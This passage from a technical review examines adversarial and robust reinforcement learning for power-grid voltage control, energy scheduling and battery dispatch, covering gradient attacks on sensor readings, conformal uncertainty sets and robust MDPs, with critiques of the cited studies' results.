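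Chung and Zhang used PowerGym, an open-source simulator. Its 123-bus network has four capacitor banks, seven tap changers and four batteries, and they added the 20 solar inverters. These devices allow roughly 10⁴⁴ combinations of settings each hour. Fan and colleagues warn that growth in the number of combinations makes the problem hard for a DDQN, which has to score every available action. Chung and Zhang chose a DDQN because the settings are discrete, but they do not explain how it handles so many combinations.

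The three penalties in the reward follow PowerGym's definitions:

- The voltage penalty adds up how far each bus strays beyond the 5% limit, and is zero inside the band.
- The equipment penalty charges 1/33 for each tap position moved or capacitor switched, plus a charge for discharging batteries.
- The loss penalty is ten times the share of power lost in the network.

With these default weights, moving a tap changer one position carries the same penalty as leaving one bus 0.03 p.u. outside the band for an hour. Two controllers with similar rewards can therefore differ considerably in how well they keep voltage within the band.

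### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The formal model of a controller with falsified readings comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. A state-adversarial MDP is the tuple

(S, A, B, R, p, γ).

The states S, actions A, rewards R, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ are those of an ordinary MDP. The addition is B(s), the set of readings that an attacker may present when the true state is s. The attacker is a function ν that picks one reading, ν(s), from that set. Each hour then runs as follows:

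1. The grid is in state s.
2. The attacker replaces the true reading with ν(s).
3. The controller draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The grid moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

Only the second step is new. In the earlier example of a bus at 1.04 p.u. that appears to be at 0.96, the grid responds from 1.04. For a given policy and attacker, the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ π(a | ν(s)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

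where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The false reading appears only inside π. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the worst case affects p. A partially observable MDP doesn't fit either, because it gives each reading a fixed probability and so cannot represent an attacker who always picks the worst one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed policy has a worst attacker, and they show how to calculate that attacker's effect with a modified Bellman equation. Finding the best policy is harder, because sometimes no single policy is best in every state against its own worst attacker. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack gets no reward when the attacker swaps the readings. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it does not use the readings.

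They also prove that an attack's damage is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that a false reading can cause. This gives designers a reason to favour policies that respond smoothly to their inputs. But the bound is very loose, because at the discount factor of 0.995 that Chung and Zhang use, the constant is about 80,000 times the largest hourly reward.

The set B(s) can also represent errors that no attacker caused. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) builds it from the uncertainty in power forecasts.

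### One-step and repeated gradient attacks

A white-box attacker can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each reading to do the most harm. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

η = δ · sign(∇J).

Here η is again the change to the readings, δ is the budget, and J is a loss function based on the action the controller rates worst. FGSM generally moves every reading up or down by the full budget. It is fast but crude because the gradient is accurate only near the true readings.

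Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls back any reading that exceeds the budget. Chung and Zhang use 20 steps of 0.0125 from a random starting point, with a budget of 0.1. The steps add up to 0.25, enough to carry a reading from one end of its allowed range to the other.

Against the undefended controller, PGD reduced the estimated value of the chosen actions by twice as much as FGSM, even though it pushed fewer readings to the limit (44% against 92%). It also caused nearly twice as many voltage violations, but FGSM reduced the reward more. Chung and Zhang attribute this to PGD being better at steering the controller towards unsafe voltages. The design of the reward may also contribute, because it depends on the size of each excursion and includes a penalty for moving equipment, while the violation count treats all excursions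 alike. FGSM may have caused fewer but larger excursions, or more switching.

### How the attacks enter training

Training lasts 9,000 episodes, each a simulated day, and the first 1,000 contain no attacks. After that, the program attacks with a probability of 0.5. An ordinary training record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, s′. In an attacked update, the program replaces s′ with a version altered by PGD, s′ₐ, and trains the network towards

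r + γ · max Q(s′ₐ, a′), with the maximum taken over the next action a′.

In the state-adversarial MDP, a misled controller picks its action from the false reading, but the action takes effect in the true state, so its value should be Q(s′, a′). The training target instead uses Q(s′ₐ, a′), as if the grid had really moved to the false state. The published algorithm also selects actions from unaltered readings, so, as written, it never trains the controller on the real consequences of acting on false ones. It makes the controller's estimates more pessimistic, which may be enough to improve its behaviour, but it prepares the controller for an attack less directly than training that followed the MDP would.

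Chung and Zhang delay the attacks because strong perturbations early in training caused instability and overfitting to the attack. Pan and colleagues had similar trouble training a transmission controller under attack from the start. Waiting probably also helps because the attack relies on the controller's own estimates of which actions are bad, and those estimates are unreliable early in training.

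Starting the attacks after 1,000 episodes may still be too early. The controller explores by acting at random, at first all the time, and the random share is then repeatedly multiplied by 0.9995 until it reaches 1%. If this happens once per episode, the share reaches about 1% just as training ends, and the controller is still acting at random about 61% of the time when the attacks begin.

Training can also vary the strength of the attack. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attacks of fixed strength tend to be either too destructive or too weak for an agent to learn from. They compare the problem to crossing a narrow bridge, where an error that would be harmless on open ground makes success impossible. Their method adjusts each attack so that the agent can still obtain a chosen share of the gap between normal and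 worst-case reward. At intermediate settings, this preserved performance when there was no attack and protected against a wider range of attack strengths than fixed-strength training did.

### Results on the 123-bus network

Chung and Zhang trained one controller without attacks, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and tested each for 50 simulated days. A dash marks a figure they do not report.

| Controller | Test attack | Reward per day | Voltage violations | Switches per hour |
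|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | −7.11 | 650 | – |
| Undefended | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 | – |
| Undefended | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 | – |
| FGSM-trained | None | −6.88 | – | – |
| FGSM-trained | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| FGSM-trained | PGD | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| PGD-trained | None | −6.73 | – | – |
| PGD-trained | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
| PGD-trained | PGD | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

The PGD-trained controller had no violations under either attack. The FGSM-trained controller had none under FGSM and 257 under PGD, so training on the cruder attack gave good but incomplete protection against the finer one. Both did far better under attack than the undefended controller, by a margin too large to dismiss as noise.

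The attacks still worsened the PGD-trained controller's reward, by 36% under FGSM and 26% under PGD. No voltages left the band in these tests, so the voltage penalty was zero and the whole loss must have come from operating equipment and from power lost in the lines. An attacker could therefore still waste energy and wear out devices.

Earlier results with this kind of training were much less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested a deep Q-network that had trained on the video game Pong with half its frames under attack. Its score without attacks fell from a perfect 21 to about 10, and under attack it still got the worst possible score, −21. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the robustness from early work of this type as limited.

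The voltage task may simply be easier. Fan and colleagues rank the 123-bus network as the least violation-prone of PowerGym's four, at least without solar panels. The attacker in this study also alters only the voltage readings, leaving the battery charge levels and previous device settings intact, so a controller could gain protection by relying less on voltage readings, and one that ignored them would be immune. The PGD-trained controller still uses them, since its switching rate changes with the type of attack. A comparison with fixed device settings would show how much the voltage readings help on this network, but Chung and Zhang do not include one.

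### Computing time and equipment wear

Each PGD attack needs 20 extra gradient calculations, while FGSM needs one. Since the program attacks about half the time, training after the first 1,000 episodes needs roughly 11 times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. Total time should increase by less, because the simulator must also solve the power flow equations. Chung and Zhang acknowledge the extra computation and somewhat slower convergence but give no training times. Once deployed, the defended controller needs no more computation than the undefended one.

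The effect on equipment is harder to judge. The PGD-trained controller made 39% more switches per hour under FGSM than under PGD, while the FGSM-trained controller made 5% fewer under PGD than under FGSM. Chung and Zhang treat the extra switching as part of how the PGD-trained controller handles an unfamiliar attack. But these percentages only compare one attack with another. There are no switching figures for days without an attack, which make up nearly all of a controller's operating life, so we can't tell whether the defence increases switching on those days.

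The type of device also matters, because switching wears the moving contacts of a tap changer but causes little wear in an inverter, which changes its output electronically. The PGD-trained controller makes between 150 and 209 switches a day across 35 devices, but the published totals do not separate inverters from tap changers.

### Why clean performance rose

The PGD-trained controller's clean reward was 5% better than the undefended controller's, although defences usually reduce normal performance somewhat. Chung and Zhang suggest that attacks improve exploration by exposing the controller to conditions it would otherwise rarely meet. The undefended controller did learn more slowly, and it seems not to have mastered the task, since it committed 650 violations without any attack. Pan and colleagues also found that an imperfect controller's clean score rose after adversarial training on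 transmission grids.

A different defence has also improved clean performance outside energy. Zhang and colleagues penalised a policy for changing its action when the readings changed slightly. This raised the clean reward from about 5,270 to 6,620 on a simulated humanoid robot, which is a hard task to learn. Clean performance stayed about the same on two easier robots.

Chance is another possible explanation. RL results can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Fan and colleagues repeated their PowerGym experiments with ten random seeds, and Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 controllers per robot to check their main method. Chung and Zhang report a single result for each controller, and their test days come from only three load profiles, scaled up or down by as much as 20%. The gap in clean reward is 0.38 per day, equal to the penalty for moving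 tap changers by about 12 positions in total at PowerGym's default weights. A second training run could plausibly differ by that much.

The clean reward also does not show how well the defended controllers hold voltage on a normal day. A controller with no violations under attack would probably not have many in normal operation, but that number is not reported.

Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect no trade-off. If false readings never change the best action, the policy that is optimal without attacks is also optimal under them. They argue that exceptions are rare in complex tasks, and support this with experiments on video games and simulated robots. Voltage control with a budget of 0.1 does not fit that condition well, because a false reading can make a bus at 1.06 p.u., which needs its voltage lowered, look like one at 0.96 p.u., which does not.

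### A budget twice the permitted deviation

PowerGym reports voltages per unit, so the budget of 0.1 is most likely 0.1 p.u., twice the permitted deviation. Under an attack of that size, the controller can't tell from a reading of 1.00 alone whether to raise the voltage, lower it or do nothing. It can withstand every such attack only by using other information, such as the unaltered battery readings, or by keeping the devices at settings that are safe over a wide range of conditions.

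Chung and Zhang say they chose 0.1 to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states. That is large compared with ordinary meter error. The equipment standard IEEE 1547-2018 requires steady voltage measurements to be accurate to 1%, a tenth of the budget, according to a summary by the engineering firm Pure Power. The pattern of changes may be even less realistic than their size. The attack can raise one bus's reading by 0.1 and lower its neighbour's by 0.1, a jump that the power flow equations would rarely allow on a short line. Operators who check readings against those equations would have a good chance of noticing. To stay hidden, an attacker would need to make smaller changes, or changes that are consistent with each other.

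A large budget is still useful as a stress test. A controller that withstood every change up to 0.1 would also withstand every change up to 0.05. But FGSM and PGD test only a few of the possible changes, and FGSM places nearly all of them at the limit. Good results against these attacks do not show how the controller would respond to a consistent shift of 0.03 across a whole feeder. Tests at several budgets would help, but Chung and Zhang use only one.

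### Attacks designed against the defended controller

Chung and Zhang tested the defended controllers with the same two attack methods used in training. The attacks probably used each defended controller's own gradients, which makes them a fairer test than replaying attacks computed for the undefended controller. Chung and Zhang justify their choice of attacks by citing work outside RL that treats PGD as the strongest attack based on first-order gradients. Their version of PGD has two weaknesses, which are that it works on one hour's readings at a time and relies on the controller's own action values.

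Zhang and colleagues show how much the second weakness can matter. They first attacked a robustly trained controller for a simulated hopping robot using gradients from a value estimate learned during the controller's training. The controller's reward was about 3,670, no worse than without an attack. When they instead used a separate value estimate learned specifically for the attack, the reward fell by about 60%, to about 1,400.

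An attacker can also plan ahead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, a later study by some of the same researchers, start from the fact that a fixed controller and its environment together form an ordinary MDP for the attacker, with the reward reversed. Any standard RL algorithm can then train the attacker, which needs no access to the controller's parameters. In tests on two simulated robots, earlier attacks made the robots stop, while the learned attacker made them move backwards. It also further reduced the reward of controllers with robust training. (The study goes on to train attacker and controller in alternation.)

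On a distribution network, a learned attacker might trick the controller into draining its batteries in the afternoon so that they are empty at the evening peak. An attack that considers one hour at a time would find such a plan only by chance. Chung and Zhang found zero violations under FGSM and PGD at a budget of 0.1, but they did not try a learned attacker, and their result may not hold against a more capable attacker.

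This cycle of defences and stronger attacks has led some researchers to look for guarantees instead. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) build on methods that add random noise to the readings before the policy acts. Small changes by an attacker then alter the controller's behaviour only gradually, so they can compute a minimum expected performance that holds for every attack within the budget. They found that training the policy to be more risk-averse raised this minimum up to a point, then lowered it.

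Their experiments cover standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, but no power network. Their budget also limits the combined change over a whole episode. If an attacker shifts 123 voltage readings by 0.1 each for 24 hours, the combined change (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 5.4, or 54 times the change to a single reading. A certificate for Volt-VAR control would have to remain useful at that scale to cover the attacks in Chung and Zhang's tests.

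## Uncertain forecasts and missing measurements: robust voltage control and scheduling

Most of the wrong inputs a grid controller receives are not caused by attacks. A cloud may arrive earlier than forecast, or a feeder may have too few meters to show conditions at its far end. Chung and Zhang hardened their controller with simulated attacks, but a designer can also prepare a controller for a set of plausible inputs, called an uncertainty set.

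Researchers have tried this by giving the controller a forecast interval, by training it on deliberately pessimistic estimates, and by penalising it for reacting strongly to small changes in its inputs. Of the three main studies below, only the one that used the penalty tested its controller against an attacker.

### Turning past forecast errors into a range

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a forecasting model's past errors to put a range around its next forecast. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the designer trains the model on one part of the data and measures its errors on another part, the calibration set. Suppose a solar forecast missed by these amounts on 19 calibration days, in kilowatts and sorted by size:

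2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 24, 27, 31, 36, 42, 60

For a 90% range, the designer multiplies 0.9 by 20 (the number of errors plus one) and takes the error with that rank. The 18th smallest error is 42 kW, so a forecast of 300 kW becomes a range of 258 to 342 kW. For a 95% range, the rank is 19 and the error is 60 kW, which gives a range of 240 to 360 kW. This range is 43% wider because it depends on the largest error in the sample.

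The method works because, if the next day resembles the calibration days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 42 kW. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025), which applies the method to power outages, points out that the errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution.

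The days must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Energy data meet this condition only roughly, since weather changes with the seasons and equipment ages. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat wind forecast errors as approximately exchangeable in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* and recommend recalibrating from time to time. An attacker violates the condition outright, because the attacker chooses errors deliberately instead of drawing them at random from the same source as the earlier ones.

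The guarantee also holds on average over all days, so a 90% range could be too narrow on most stormy days and wider than necessary on clear ones.

### A voltage controller that receives the forecast interval

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System*, Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos combine conformal prediction with DDPG and its pair of acting and scoring networks. Their controller sets voltage regulators, capacitor banks and solar inverters every half hour, using forecasts of load and solar output. The method has four steps:

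1. A conformal method for time series, EnbPI, computes each past error with models that did not train on that data point. It then puts a 95% interval around the next forecast of each solar unit's output and of the load.
2. The program adds the lower and upper ends of these intervals to the controller's usual observation, which contains the forecast power at each bus, the previous device settings and the time.
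3. The acting network chooses the settings, and a simulator calculates the voltages and losses. The reward penalises power losses, the number of voltages outside the band and switching.
4. The scoring network adjusts its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ includes the next set of intervals. The acting network then shifts towards actions with higher scores.

The paper first presents the task as a worst-case problem,

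min over u of max over (load, solar output) in the uncertainty set of J,

where u is the list of device settings and J is the cost. But the algorithm never looks for the maximum. Chen and colleagues explain that they adjust the observation instead of calculating the worst outcome, so their "adversarial state" is the ordinary observation with the ends of the intervals attached. This can still help. A wide interval warns the controller that a forecast is unreliable, and the controller may learn to leave more room below the voltage limit. But it learns from average reward, so nothing guarantees its performance at the worst point of the set.

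The amount of forecast error in training is also unclear. Chen and colleagues trained the controllers with actual loads and solar output and then tested them with forecasts. If the training observations contained the true values, training would have done little to teach the controllers to act cautiously based on the intervals.

### Losses and voltage violations on three feeders

Chen and colleagues tested their controller on modified versions of three standard feeders with 3, 8 and 20 solar units. They used 70% of 27,649 half-hourly records for training and the rest for testing. They compared the controller with three ordinary RL controllers and with mixed-integer conic programming (MICP), a conventional method that optimises the settings on an approximate model of the network. The table gives the mean power loss and the share of voltages outside the permitted band.

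| Controller | 13-bus feeder | 123-bus feeder | 8,500-node feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICP | 36.0 kW, 0% | 146 kW, 0% | 451 kW, 0% |
| Deep Q-network | 35.0 kW, 2.5% | 124 kW, 10.5% | 227 kW, 8.4% |
| SAC | 38.1 kW, 4.4% | 126 kW, 6.6% | 230 kW, 8.6% |
| DDPG | 38.0 kW, 2.3% | 128 kW, 7.6% | 350 kW, 6.3% |
| Robust DDPG | 41.1 kW, 0% | 133 kW, 0% | 392 kW, 0% |

The robust controller kept every voltage within the band on all three feeders, but its power losses were 8%, 4% and 12% higher than ordinary DDPG's. On the largest feeder, the difference was 42 kW, or about $0.84 an hour at the study's price of $20 per megawatt-hour. The deep Q-network lost far less power there, but it broke voltage limits, which gave it more freedom to reduce losses, so its figure isn't a fair benchmark.

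The conventional method, MICP, also had no violations. It was clearly better than the robust controller on the smallest feeder, where its losses were 12% lower and its voltages stayed further below the upper limit, peaking at 1.028 p.u. instead of 1.048. The robust controller had lower losses on the two larger feeders. It was also much faster. MICP took 52 seconds per decision on the 123-bus feeder and over half an hour on the largest feeder, which is too slow for half-hourly control. The robust controller took 66 milliseconds on the largest feeder, about the same as ordinary DDPG.

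It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the intervals. The ordinary RL controllers put up to a tenth of all voltages out of band, and forecast error may not be the only reason. Running them with perfect forecasts would show how many violations came from poor training. Giving the robust controller intervals of the wrong width would show whether it uses them. Chen and colleagues report neither test, and they used only one confidence level. They also don't compare total switching, so the effect on equipment wear is unknown.

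The paper models forecast errors as adversarial attacks, but the errors in these tests were natural. The zero violation rates are therefore evidence of robustness to natural uncertainty only.

### A deliberately low value estimate for feeders with few sensors

When a feeder has few meters, many different conditions produce the same readings. An ordinary scoring network, or critic, learns the average result of an action across those conditions. An action can therefore score well even though it causes serious voltage problems in some of those conditions.

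Liu, Guo and Xu (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, replace this average with a *conservative critic*, which estimates a low quantile of the reward. They set the quantile τ at 0.2, so the true reward should fall below the estimate only about 20% of the time. To achieve this, they use a training error that punishes optimism more than pessimism:

- If the estimate Q is above the observed reward r, the error is (1 − τ)(Q − r), or 0.8 per unit.
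- If Q is below r, the error is τ(r − Q), or 0.2 per unit.

Suppose ten network conditions are equally likely given the same readings. Setting A causes no violation in seven of them and a penalty of 10 in the other three, while setting B always causes a penalty of 4. The average reward is −3 for A and −4 for B, so an ordinary critic rates A higher. The 0.2 quantile is −10 for A and −4 for B, so the conservative critic rates B higher.

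The conservative critic can miss rare, severe failures. If setting A caused a penalty of 30 in just one of the ten conditions, its average reward would still be −3, but its 0.2 quantile would be 0. The conservative critic would then rate A as harmless, while the ordinary critic would count the penalty in its average. The method protects against fairly common problems, but an attacker would look for rare ones. A lower quantile would miss fewer of them, but it would make the controller more cautious in normal operation and take more data to estimate.

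Liu and colleagues apply the quantile only to voltage violations. A separate critic estimates average power losses, for which an occasional bad result matters less. Because inverters can change their output quickly and freely, the controller can treat each decision separately and maximise only the immediate reward.

Missing meters also make the reward hard to compute, because the total loss depends on demand and generation at every bus. Liu and colleagues instead use a single meter at the substation. The power entering there equals demand minus local generation plus losses, so for a given demand and generation, the settings that draw the least power also have the lowest losses. They reward the controller for reducing this reading and penalise voltage violations only at buses with meters.

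Liu and colleagues tested the method on networks of 33, 69 and 118 buses. With the fewest sensors, the controller had only 4, 6 and 11 measurements respectively, consisting of the substation power and the voltages at buses with controllable devices. Its results still came close to those of a standard RL controller with complete measurements. The conservative critic reduced voltage violations considerably and increased losses slightly at every level of metering. They present this comparison only in graphs, so the exact trade-off between violations and losses is hard to state.

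Buses without meters had slightly more violations than buses with them, but far fewer than with no control. Learning was less stable at first on the two larger networks when sensors were scarce. The method doesn't yet cover tap changers, capacitor banks or batteries, so it avoids the mix of discrete and continuous settings that Chen and colleagues had to handle.

All the readings that did arrive were true. A controller with only four measurements may be especially vulnerable to a false one, because it has little to check it against. A false reading from the substation meter is a particular concern, since during training it would corrupt the reward as well as the observation. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) tests a different controller for grids with few sensors, adding measurement noise and errors in the grid model. These tests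 are closer to field conditions but still don't include an attacker.

### Penalising large reactions to small changes in the readings

In *Enhancing cyber-resilience in integrated energy system scheduling with demand response*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) did test an attack. Their scheduler runs a local system that supplies electricity, gas and heat. Every hour, it sets a gas-fired microturbine that produces both power and heat, an electric boiler and a unit that converts electricity to gas. It also sets customers' prices to encourage them to shift their demand. The reward is the operator's profit, minus penalties for failing to balance the heat supply or changing the equipment's output too fast.

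The attacker falsifies the heat demand. Without a defence, the scheduler responds by running the boiler much harder, running the microturbine less and drawing more on its heat store. The store partly limits the damage, but the operator still pays to meet demand that doesn't exist.

The defence follows from the result by Zhang and colleagues that an attack can do only limited damage if false readings barely change the policy's actions. Li and colleagues add a *smoothness penalty* to SAC. If μ(s) is the average action the policy chooses for readings s, and B(s) is the set of false readings an attacker could present, the penalty for each state is

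max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖²,

the largest squared change in action that any allowed false reading could cause. The training program adds this to the policy's usual loss, multiplied by a coefficient κ that sets how much smoothness counts compared with profit.

Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so the program calculates a range that must contain every possible action. A basic way to do this, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of the readings through each layer of the neural network. For example, one unit might compute twice the heat demand minus the wind output, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wind output is 0.2 and the attacker can move a heat demand of 0.5 by up to 0.1, the unit's output lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Over many layers, these ranges can become much too wide, so Li and colleagues combine this technique with CROWN, which is slower but gives tighter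 ranges. They then penalise the squared width of the final range.

In the example, training could halve the width by lowering the weight on heat demand from two to one. The false reading would then have half the effect, but so would a real change in demand. A scheduler that ignored heat demand would have no smoothness penalty but would heat the buildings badly. The coefficient κ has to balance resistance to false readings against response to real changes, and the right balance depends on how often large changes in measured demand are real.

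Chung and Zhang trained only on the false readings that a gradient attack found. The calculated range covers the actions for every reading in B(s), so no search within that set can produce an action outside the range. A low penalty during training encourages a narrow range, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum profit or an equally narrow range for readings that weren't used in training.

Training lasted 1,000 epochs. The first 500 had no penalty. The size of the false readings then increased gradually over the next 300 epochs and stayed at its full level for the last 200.

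### What a 10% improvement under attack means

Li and colleagues report that the defended scheduler had 10% better economic performance than ordinary SAC under attack. They compared the two over 50 episodes without an attack, followed by 50 with one. The undefended scheduler's reward fell sharply once the attack began, while the defended scheduler's stayed higher. They also report that the defended scheduler did better in normal operation.

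The 10% figure compares two schedulers under attack, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage the defence prevented. Suppose the normal profit is 100. If the attack lowers the undefended scheduler's profit to 90, a 10% improvement brings it to 99 and removes nearly all the damage. If the attack lowers it to 50, the same improvement brings it only to 55. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs both schedulers' profits with and without an attack.

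The test also used the same attack that the designers had used to define B(s). The policy has no particular protection against a false gas price or wind reading, which would fall outside that set. The test did not include an adaptive attacker, who might keep the reported heat demand within the set but choose the hours when even a small change in the schedule is expensive.

### How wide the set should be

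Stratigakos and colleagues measured the cost of a wider set when deciding, 15 minutes ahead, how much spare generating capacity to hold in case wind power differs from its forecast. In this problem, they could solve for the worst case in the set. They used robust optimisation instead of RL, so the quality of a learned policy doesn't affect their results.

They chose the size of the set in two ways. Standard conformal calibration makes the set large enough to contain the actual wind output as often as the target requires. *Decision calibration* makes it only large enough for the resulting schedule to stay within the grid's limits that often. It starts from the conformal set and shrinks it in steps, each time recalculating the schedule for past cases and counting how many would have broken a limit.

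The table shows the size of the set on a small grid with two wind plants, for the set shape with the lowest cost:

| Target reliability | Set size, standard conformal calibration | Set size, decision calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 2.56 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 3.66 | 2.42 |
| 95% | 5.16 | 3.37 |

In both columns, raising reliability from 90% to 95% enlarges the set more than raising it from 80% to 90%, because the last few percentage points depend on rare, large errors.

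Standard calibration also exceeded the designer's target by more. On average, its schedules stayed within limits 11.5 percentage points more often than the target, compared with 3.2 points for decision calibration. An error can fall outside the set without causing trouble, for instance if it relieves a busy line. The cheapest schedule with standard calibration cost between $0.93 and $1.89 more per 15-minute period, depending on the target.

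The shape of the set matters too. Chen and colleagues give each forecast its own interval, so the set is a box that includes the case where every forecast is wrong in the worst direction at once. A method that plans for every point in a box has to guard against combinations that almost never occur naturally. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* reduces this problem by combining a range for each region's outages with a range for the whole system.

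Extra robustness can also cost money without adding protection. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) removed parts of a home energy controller one at a time. One part was distributionally robust, meaning that it prepared for the worst probability distribution within a set. Another was a guard that acts on the measured indoor temperature. With perfect forecasts, the results over a year were:

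| Version | Cost (NZD) | Hours outside comfort limits | Days with an electric vehicle violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete controller | 3,273 | 103.6 | 0 |
| No distributionally robust part | 3,109 | 103.2 | 0 |
| No guard | 3,025 | 877.0 | 122.2 |
| Guard added only after training | 3,070 | 196.2 | 0 |

The distributionally robust part raised the cost by 5% and prevented no violations. In a separate stress test, it reduced the days with a vehicle violation from 245 to 214 for a similar extra cost, but a simpler version that only tightened the limit had 205 such days and cost less. In normal operation, the guard accounted for most of the reduction in violations, and it worked better when the controller had trained with it.

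The guard also made the controller less dependent on forecasts. When forecasts got worse, a conventional controller that optimises using them went from 103 to 1,443 hours outside the comfort limits. The learned controllers' performance barely changed, because the forecast is only one of their inputs and the guard relies on the actual temperature.

*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) trained separate agents to restore power after an outage, with forecast errors ranging from 0% to 25%. As the errors grew, the agents learned more slowly and their rewards became more variable.

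### Whether protection against natural errors stops an attacker

Protection against natural errors only partly protects against attacks, because an attacker can choose combinations of errors that rarely occur naturally. Chen and colleagues' tests used a 123-bus feeder with eight solar units. If the units' errors were independent, all eight would fall inside their 95% intervals only about 66% of the time. But one cloud can affect every unit, so the errors tend to occur together and in the same direction. An attacker could raise some values and lower others while keeping each inside its interval, a combination that may never have appeared in the controller's training.

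An attacker could also tamper with the intervals by falsifying the recent data EnbPI uses to build them. This would move the forecast and its interval together. If the false data made past forecasts look more accurate than they were, the interval would become too narrow and the controller would leave too little margin for forecast error.

Protection against an attacker helps with ordinary uncertainty more than the reverse, at least for meter noise. Li and colleagues' penalty limits how much the policy responds to any small change in the readings, whatever its cause. It is less suited to real changes in demand, because a smooth policy also responds less to those.

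The most economical set for natural errors may be a poor one for attacks. Decision calibration removes protection that past data show to be unnecessary, but an attacker can cause errors that don't appear in those data. Standard calibration leaves an unneeded margin of 11.5 percentage points on average, which is wasteful on ordinary days but could absorb some unexpected errors. Stratigakos and colleagues tested only on recorded wind data. A straightforward test for attacks would be to search for the most damaging wind error of a given size and compare how often the schedules from each method break a limit.

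## Changed prices and grid behaviour: robust Markov decision processes for battery dispatch

A battery controller can fail even when its readings are correct and every line is in service. One trained on two years of electricity prices learns how prices usually move from one hour to the next, and it may lose money when the market changes. A *robust Markov decision process* (robust MDP) accounts for such changes by replacing the single set of transition probabilities with a range of them. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case performance across that range.

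*RL-ADN* (2024), which describes a training environment for storage on distribution networks, separates the physics of the network and battery from outside changes in prices, demand and renewable output. Engineers can model the physics fairly accurately but must estimate the outside changes from past data, so most of the uncertainty lies in those estimates.

A robust MDP keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP and adds an uncertainty set U of possible transition functions P. The objective is

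max over π of min over P in U of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The controller still receives true readings, unlike in the state-adversarial MDP used for falsified voltages.

### Sell now or wait

Suppose a battery holds 1 MWh. The operator can sell it now for €50 or wait until the evening, when the price will be €100 with probability p and €20 otherwise. Waiting is worth

100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p.

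At p = 0.5 this comes to €60, so an ordinary controller waits. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst case is p = 0.3 and waiting is worth only €44, so the robust policy sells now. Compared with waiting, selling now gains €6 on average if p is 0.3, but loses €10 if p is 0.5 and €26 if p is 0.7.

Only the lower end of the range affects the decision. Waiting is better whenever p is above 0.375, so with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 both the robust policy and the ordinary one would wait. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.35 reverses the robust policy's decision and raises the cost at p = 0.5 from zero to €10. A slightly larger uncertainty set can make a policy much more conservative.

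If p is always either 0.3 or 0.5, selling now earns more on average only if p is 0.3 more than 62.5% of the time. The robust MDP doesn't use how often each value occurs, so the operator has to account for that when choosing the uncertainty set.

### The robust Bellman equation and rectangularity

For decisions over many hours, the worst case enters the Bellman equation at every step:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′) ].

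Here U(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities allowed for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The inner minimum is the only difference from the ordinary equation. In the battery example, it replaces €60 with €44.

The equation relies on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the worst case for each state and action is independent of the worst case for every other. It is called rectangularity because the possible pairs of two probabilities fill a rectangle when each can vary freely within its own interval.

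Rectangularity makes the problem tractable by letting a program solve a small minimisation for each state and action instead of one large problem for all of them. The program starts with a guess for V, applies the equation to every state and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single solution. With γ at 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces this theory to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

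Solving general robust MDPs without rectangularity is NP-hard, according to *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025), which cites a 2013 proof by Wiesemann and colleagues. This means no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

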